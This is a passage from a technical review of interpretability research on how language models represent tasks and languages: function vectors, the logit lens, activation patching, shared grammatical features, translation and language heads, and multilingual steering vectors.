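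The vectors grouped by task in a t-SNE plot, although the representations of the pictures and words themselves did not. The paper also reports cosine similarities with a proper baseline, but these compare language models with the vision models built on them. Idefics2 and LLaVA are based on language models that learned from text alone. Given the same text demonstrations, the vision models and their underlying language models had vectors with average similarities of 0.89 and 0.95, against 0.58 for mismatched pairs. Further training on images therefore left the text vectors largely unchanged.

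Luo and colleagues also derived task vectors from instructions and describe the task representation as the same for instructions and examples. Davidson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but they compared the heads responsible, whereas Luo and colleagues took the model's whole state and tested whether it produced the right answer. Different heads could write vectors with the same effect.

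### How much does language change the vector?

The most reliable comparison is between language and question type, because Opiełka and colleagues tested both on the same models and relations. By every measure they used, changing the prompt from English to French altered the function vector less than changing it from open-ended to multiple-choice.

| Change in the prompt | Influential heads | Effect of the vector |
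|---|---|---|
| English to French or Spanish | Four of the top five are the usual ones | Right relation, sometimes in the wrong language |
| Open-ended to multiple choice | One to four of the top five are the usual ones | Mostly promotes the format of the answer |
| Demonstrations to instructions | Four to seven of 20 shared | Both start the task |
| Text to images | Not compared | Starts the task, often better than a vector from images |

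Language probably also changes the heads less than replacing demonstrations with instructions does. This is less certain, because the studies used different models and the strongest heads may be more stable than the top 20. Switching from text to images is harder to compare with switching languages. The text vectors transferred well, but only the questions became images and the answers were still words, whereas translating an antonym task into French changes both.

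These studies suggest that function vectors depend mainly on what the model has to produce. When the set of answers stays the same, as with pictures or emotion labels, a vector from another source works nearly as well or better. When the answers are in French, the same heads still promote the right opposites but also carry some information about the language. Multiple choice changes the task more, because the model has to find the answer in the prompt instead of recalling it. In the 2025 paper, the heads in the function vector responded more strongly to this difference than to any other property of the prompts, including the relation. That would explain why multiple-choice vectors remained separate when the answer was a word.

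However, all the multiple-choice prompts were in English. French prompts that still asked for a letter would change the language of the questions but not the answers. If function vectors depend mostly on the answers, the French and English ones should be nearly identical.

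## Can the task be separated from the language of the answer?

A function vector from French antonym prompts can make a model produce English opposites, but it can also push the model towards French words. Both effects would make sense if the model represents what to say separately from which language to say it in, and the vector contains some of each. The task part would let the vector work in another language, and the language part would make French words more likely.

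### English words in the middle layers

The idea grew out of the question of how Llama 2 can answer in Chinese when about 90 per cent of its training text is English and only 0.13 per cent is Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the model goes through English internally. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

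One prompt translates French words into Chinese and ends with "fleur". The final layer gives the Chinese word, 花, but some earlier layers give "flower". When the largest Llama 2 translates into Chinese, the lens shows no sensible word in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. English words dominate from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese ones only in the last ten layers. English also appears first when the model fills a gap in a Chinese sentence, with no other language in the prompt. When the model only repeats a Chinese word, Chinese appears as early as English.

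Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and back, because the lens detects only the part of the state that resembles output words, and this part is small until the last layers.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a state has two numbers, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for the concept of a flower. The output vector for "flower" is $(-1, 2)$ and the one for 花 is $(1, 1)$, so the English word has the stronger link to the concept. The lens scores each word by multiplying its vector with the state:

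| State | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 3)$, concept only | 6 | 3 |
| $(2, 3)$, concept and Chinese | 4 | 5 |

The lens would show English first and then Chinese, although the state never had an English part.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger bias toward English. They applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that words with substantial meaning pass through a state close to English, whatever the input and output languages. They also report that steering works better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors from the language of the prompt and answer. This advantage suggests that the shared part isn't neutral between languages, but English vectors could instead be less noisy because the model is better at English. The advantage isn't universal,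 since English was the weakest source for some of Xue and colleagues' emotion vectors.

*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that models are "locally monolingual" and process a question in the language of the input. For every language tested, GPT and Gemini answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation. This counts against the idea that English is always the best language for a model to work in. But translation can lose details, so the scores alone don't show what happens inside the model.

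### Changing the language but not the word

The logit lens only reads the model's state. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, changed it instead. They ran Llama 2 7B on two word-translation prompts, each with five demonstrations. The first prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the second asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the same position in the second, at one layer at a time. The two prompts differ in input language, answer language and word, so the answer shows which information came with the copied state:

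| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, Chinese for lemon | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for lemon | The answer language |
| 17–31 | "libro", Italian for book | The answer language and the word |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changed the language of the answer but not the word. The last token therefore seems to receive the language first and the word a few layers later.

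This result fits two hypotheses. The model may represent the concept of a book independently of any language and then express it in Italian. Or it may represent the German word and translate it from German into Italian. With ten languages, the first method needs ten processes, one for each answer language, while the second needs 90, one for each ordered pair of languages.

A second experiment changed the word but not the language of the answer. Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the word "lemon" with those at "book", from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at about layer 15 or earlier, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". Both hypotheses predict this, because the model could translate either a concept or a German word into Chinese.

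To distinguish them, the researchers took the state for "book" from five prompts with different input and answer languages, and inserted the average. If each state is a concept part $z$ plus a language part $l_i$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z + l_i) = z + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} l_i$$

Averaging over five languages leaves the concept part $z$ unchanged. If the language parts have the same length as $z$ and are perpendicular to it and to each other, the concept's share of the squared length rises from 1/2 to 5/6. If the model instead relies on information about which language the word came from, the averaging should make its output worse.

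The average made the Chinese word for book more likely. Averaging over different demonstrations in the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from mixing languages. The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The model could also write a definition from an averaged state about as well as when it saw the word itself.

This is good evidence against a separate translation process for every pair of languages. It is weaker evidence for a complete separation of concept and language, because an average across languages could remain readable even if each language altered the concept a little. Dumas and colleagues allow for subtler mixing, and they tested only simple, picturable words, not ones like the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (roughly, the feeling of being alone in the woods). The stage at which only the language changes is also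 less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. The order can vary too. Fierro and colleagues found that the content comes before the language when a model recalls facts.

The patched content is also a word, not a task, because the task is translation throughout. For an antonym prompt, the equivalent would be to change the answer's language, from "froid" to "cold", and still get an opposite.

### Grammar shared between languages

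Grammatical concepts are a more abstract kind of content, and closer to a task. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and similar properties in 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large set. Their setup varies only the language of the text and includes no demonstrations.

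For each grammatical property and language, researchers trained a classifier on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B or Aya 23 8B and found the 32 features that most affected its decisions. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Removing every feature that appeared in the top set of at least two languages reduced the accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 61 per cent, near chance. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages reduced it to 64 per cent, so these few widely shared features account for most of the drop. The features are fairly specific to each property, with an average overlap of 14 per cent between different properties, although masculine and singular share 41 per cent. The researchers trained the autoencoders mainly on English text, which may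 favour features that English also uses, but they checked that the autoencoders reconstruct other languages well.

Brinkmann and colleagues also used the features to change the grammar of the model's translations. For example, the same plural feature can make the model predict plural verbs in several languages. So the shared features affect the model's output, not only the classifiers.

### Separate heads for language and meaning

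*Translation Heads*, by Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, looks for the separation in attention heads, using whole sentences. A prompt contains five translated sentences followed by one still to translate, with no instruction. The researchers then damage the demonstrations in two different ways:

| Prompt | Language of the five translations | Do they match the originals? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | French | Yes |
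| Language damaged | A mixture of other languages | Yes |
| Meaning damaged | French | No |

They score the heads by activation patching, as Todd and colleagues do, but measure the rise in the right token's log-probability. A sentence has many tokens, so they measure this at the token where the intact and damaged prompts lead to the most different predictions. Heads that repair the first kind of damage are language heads, and those that repair the second are translation heads.

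The study covers 11 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It tests translation in both directions between English and ten other languages, ranging from French and Chinese to Swahili and Wolof. In Gemma 3 12B, five to ten heads stand out, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, and they are largely the same in all 20 directions.

The two kinds of head are mostly different. For the top 5 per cent of each, the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set, $J$, is 0.13. For two sets of equal size, the fraction of each that also belongs to the other is

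$$\frac{2J}{1 + J} = \frac{0.26}{1.13} \approx 0.23$$

Random sets would share 5 per cent, so the separation is substantial but not complete.

The researchers tested whether these heads are enough for translation by adding their mean outputs while the model read only "Q:", a sentence and "A:". Gemma 3 12B translated about as well with about 1 per cent of each kind of head as it did with an explicit instruction, but it translated badly with only one kind. This may help explain why the standard translation vectors of Adler and colleagues rarely gave correct answers, since selecting heads using scrambled French answers should miss many of the language heads.

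The effect of removing 1 per cent of the heads depended on the direction of translation. When the model translated out of English, removing the language heads made it switch between languages within a sentence. When it translated into English, it kept writing English whichever heads were removed, although the quality fell. Lasnier and colleagues think that English is the model's default, and that the language heads are needed mainly to override it.

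The researchers also combined language vectors from one direction with meaning vectors from another. The answer was then in the language encoded by the language vectors, with little loss of quality except where Wolof was involved. This is the most direct evidence that language and meaning are represented separately, because one can be replaced without the other.

Similarities between the vectors are also consistent with separate task and language components. In Gemma 3 12B, the strongest translation head produced similar outputs for most translation directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9. Those outputs had similarities close to 0 with the head's average output on ordinary text. The strongest language head's outputs were similar mainly when the answer language was the same, with exceptions such as Spanish and Portuguese. When the researchers passed Gemma 3 4B's language vector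 for French to the output step, the top words included "French" and "Québec". The vector for Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and the one for Portuguese gave "soccer". So the apparent language component also carries associations with the places where people speak the language.

This division helps to interpret *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, a study of word translation by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. They identified important heads by removing the name of the answer language from the prompt, which damages the answer's language more than its meaning. In Llama 2 7B, four of their top five heads for English to Chinese are language heads by Lasnier and colleagues' test, and their eighth-ranked head is a translation head. The large overlap they found between translation directions may therefore come mainly from heads that carry the answer language, whichever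 language that is. But the two methods don't agree completely, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues' top head, in the model's last layer, had almost no effect in Lasnier and colleagues' test.

### A task part plus a language part

The simplest version of the hypothesis is that the task vector is a sum, $v = c + t + l$, where $c$ is common to all the prompts, $t$ depends on the task, and $l$ depends on the language of the answer. For example, suppose each vector has three numbers. The first two depend on the task, and the third is positive for English and negative for French.

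| Task | English vector | French vector |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | $(3, 1, 2)$ | $(3, 1, -1)$ |
| Plurals | $(1, 3, 2)$ | $(1, 3, -1)$ |

Changing from English to French adds $(0, 0, -3)$ for both tasks. A researcher with three of the vectors could therefore work out the fourth.

Now suppose that the sign of the third number determines the answer language, and that a researcher injects the French antonym vector into different prompts:

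| Prompt and strength | State before | State after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, vector added once | $(0, 0, 3)$ | $(3, 1, 2)$ | English opposite |
| Mixed prompt, vector added once | $(0, 0, 0.5)$ | $(3, 1, -0.5)$ | French opposite |
| English prompt, vector multiplied by five | $(0, 0, 3)$ | $(15, 5, -2)$ | French opposite |

The same vector transfers to English in the first case and pushes the model into French in the other two, so it can be called independent of language or specific to French only for a given prompt and injection strength. The effect of these two factors would account for the French answers in the "salty" test, which combined a mixed prompt with a strong injection.

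The additive picture also makes a prediction that researchers can test without injecting anything:

$$v_{\text{ant, fr}} - v_{\text{ant, en}} - v_{\text{plu, fr}} + v_{\text{plu, en}} = 0$$

If the French plural vector were $(1, 5, -1)$ instead, the left-hand side would be $(0, -2, 0)$. French would then change the plural vector differently from the antonym vector, so no single language part could describe both. None of these studies reports this calculation for task vectors.

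### Language vectors

The offset $(0, 0, -3)$ is a language vector, and *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, by Kirtane and Huang, measures real ones. The setting has demonstrations in English and a question in another language. To compute a vector, they take groups of six questions with answers, in English and in the other language, and average the model's state over all the tokens of each group. The language vector is the mean difference between the two versions:

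$$d_{\text{fr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{fr}} - \bar h_i^{\text{en}}\right)$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average state for group $i$. If the parts simply add up, $c$ and $t$ cancel and only $l_{\text{fr}} - l_{\text{en}}$ remains.

They then add a multiple of this vector to the stream at one layer, for example at the tokens of the English demonstrations. Two of the datasets, MGSM and MSVAMP, contain arithmetic word problems. The third, XNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether one follows from the other. The answers are numbers or English labels, and the worked reasoning in the demonstrations stays in English, so the experiment varies the language of the question but not of the answer.

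These are the average accuracies over 12 languages for MGSM, 14 for XNLI and nine for MSVAMP, with 19 different languages in total. Each cell gives the score without and with the vector, then the score with demonstrations in the language of the question:

| Model | MGSM | XNLI | MSVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 → 65.9 (68.2) | 61.4 → 64.3 (65.0) | 65.8 → 68.6 (70.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 → 71.8 (73.2) | 74.8 → 75.5 (74.5) | 75.2 → 76.7 (77.7) |
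| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.6 → 84.2 (84.7) | 72.7 → 74.7 (76.5) | 82.1 → 83.9 (83.0) |

The vectors raise all nine averages. For Llama on MGSM, they do about as well as having the model translate the demonstrations first (65.9 against 66.1).

But only part of the gain comes from the language. Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and position separately for each language, so even a useless vector can raise the score at some settings. With random vectors, Llama's XNLI score rose from 61.4 to 63.4, about two-thirds of the gain from language vectors. On MGSM, random vectors gave less than a third of the gain.

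If a language vector contains no task information, it should also work on other tasks. The researchers tested this in Qwen2.5 7B, using only the languages that both datasets include:

| Vector from | Tested on | No vector | The tested task's own vector | The other task's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | XNLI | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| XNLI | MGSM | 73.6 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.2 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
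| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.7 | 74.3 | 72.2 |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.2 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

The vectors for MGSM and XNLI are interchangeable, although only MGSM is an arithmetic task. All four transfers that involve MSVAMP lose most or all of the benefit, and two of them score lower than with no vector. This is odd because MSVAMP and MGSM both consist of arithmetic word problems.

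Kirtane and Huang leave the cause open. The settings may be responsible, since the best strength in Llama was 3 for every XNLI language but usually 0.5 for MSVAMP, and a correct direction could easily fail at the wrong strength. The vectors may also contain information about the texts they come from. In Llama, vectors from ordinary parallel sentences slightly improved both arithmetic tasks but lowered XNLI from 61.4 to 58.9. The source text would matter much less if the difference between French and English were the same in every text.

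The vectors reflect how languages are related. Using the same parallel sentences for all 19 languages, the researchers grouped the vectors by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Hindi and Urdu are 0.024 apart, and Catalan and Galician 0.027. Spanish joins the Romance group at 0.056 and French at 0.086. Other groups, such as Basque with Turkish (0.136) and Japanese with Chinese (0.146), have less to do with ancestry.

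Random vectors are about 1 apart, but they are too easy a comparison because every language vector subtracts the same English average. If all the language parts had length 1 and were perpendicular, two language vectors would have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{(l_a - l_{\text{en}})\cdot(l_b - l_{\text{en}})}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and so a distance of 0.5. Even Japanese and Chinese are much closer than this, so the similarity isn't just due to the shared English part. Some of it may come from whatever distinguishes English from all the other languages in the model.

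### How far the parts separate

The additive picture fits the exchange of language and meaning vectors in *Translation Heads* particularly well, and it explains why averaging over languages improved the concept representations of Dumas and colleagues. It can also explain the function vectors from Spanish prompts that favoured French answers, if Spanish and French differ from English in almost the same direction. The clustering supports that similarity, although it comes from a smaller model and a different kind of vector.

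This account fits less well for languages the model knows poorly. The strongest translation head's outputs had similarities about 0.3 lower for translation directions that involve Wolof, so the supposedly shared part is not the same in those directions.

The transfers involving MSVAMP are a more general problem. Unless the settings explain them, a language vector contains some information about the task or text it came from, so subtracting it from a task vector would also remove part of the task. Some mixing is also unavoidable when the task changes with the language. Most Chinese nouns have no separate plural, so no fixed offset could turn both the English antonym vector and the English plural vector into their Chinese counterparts.
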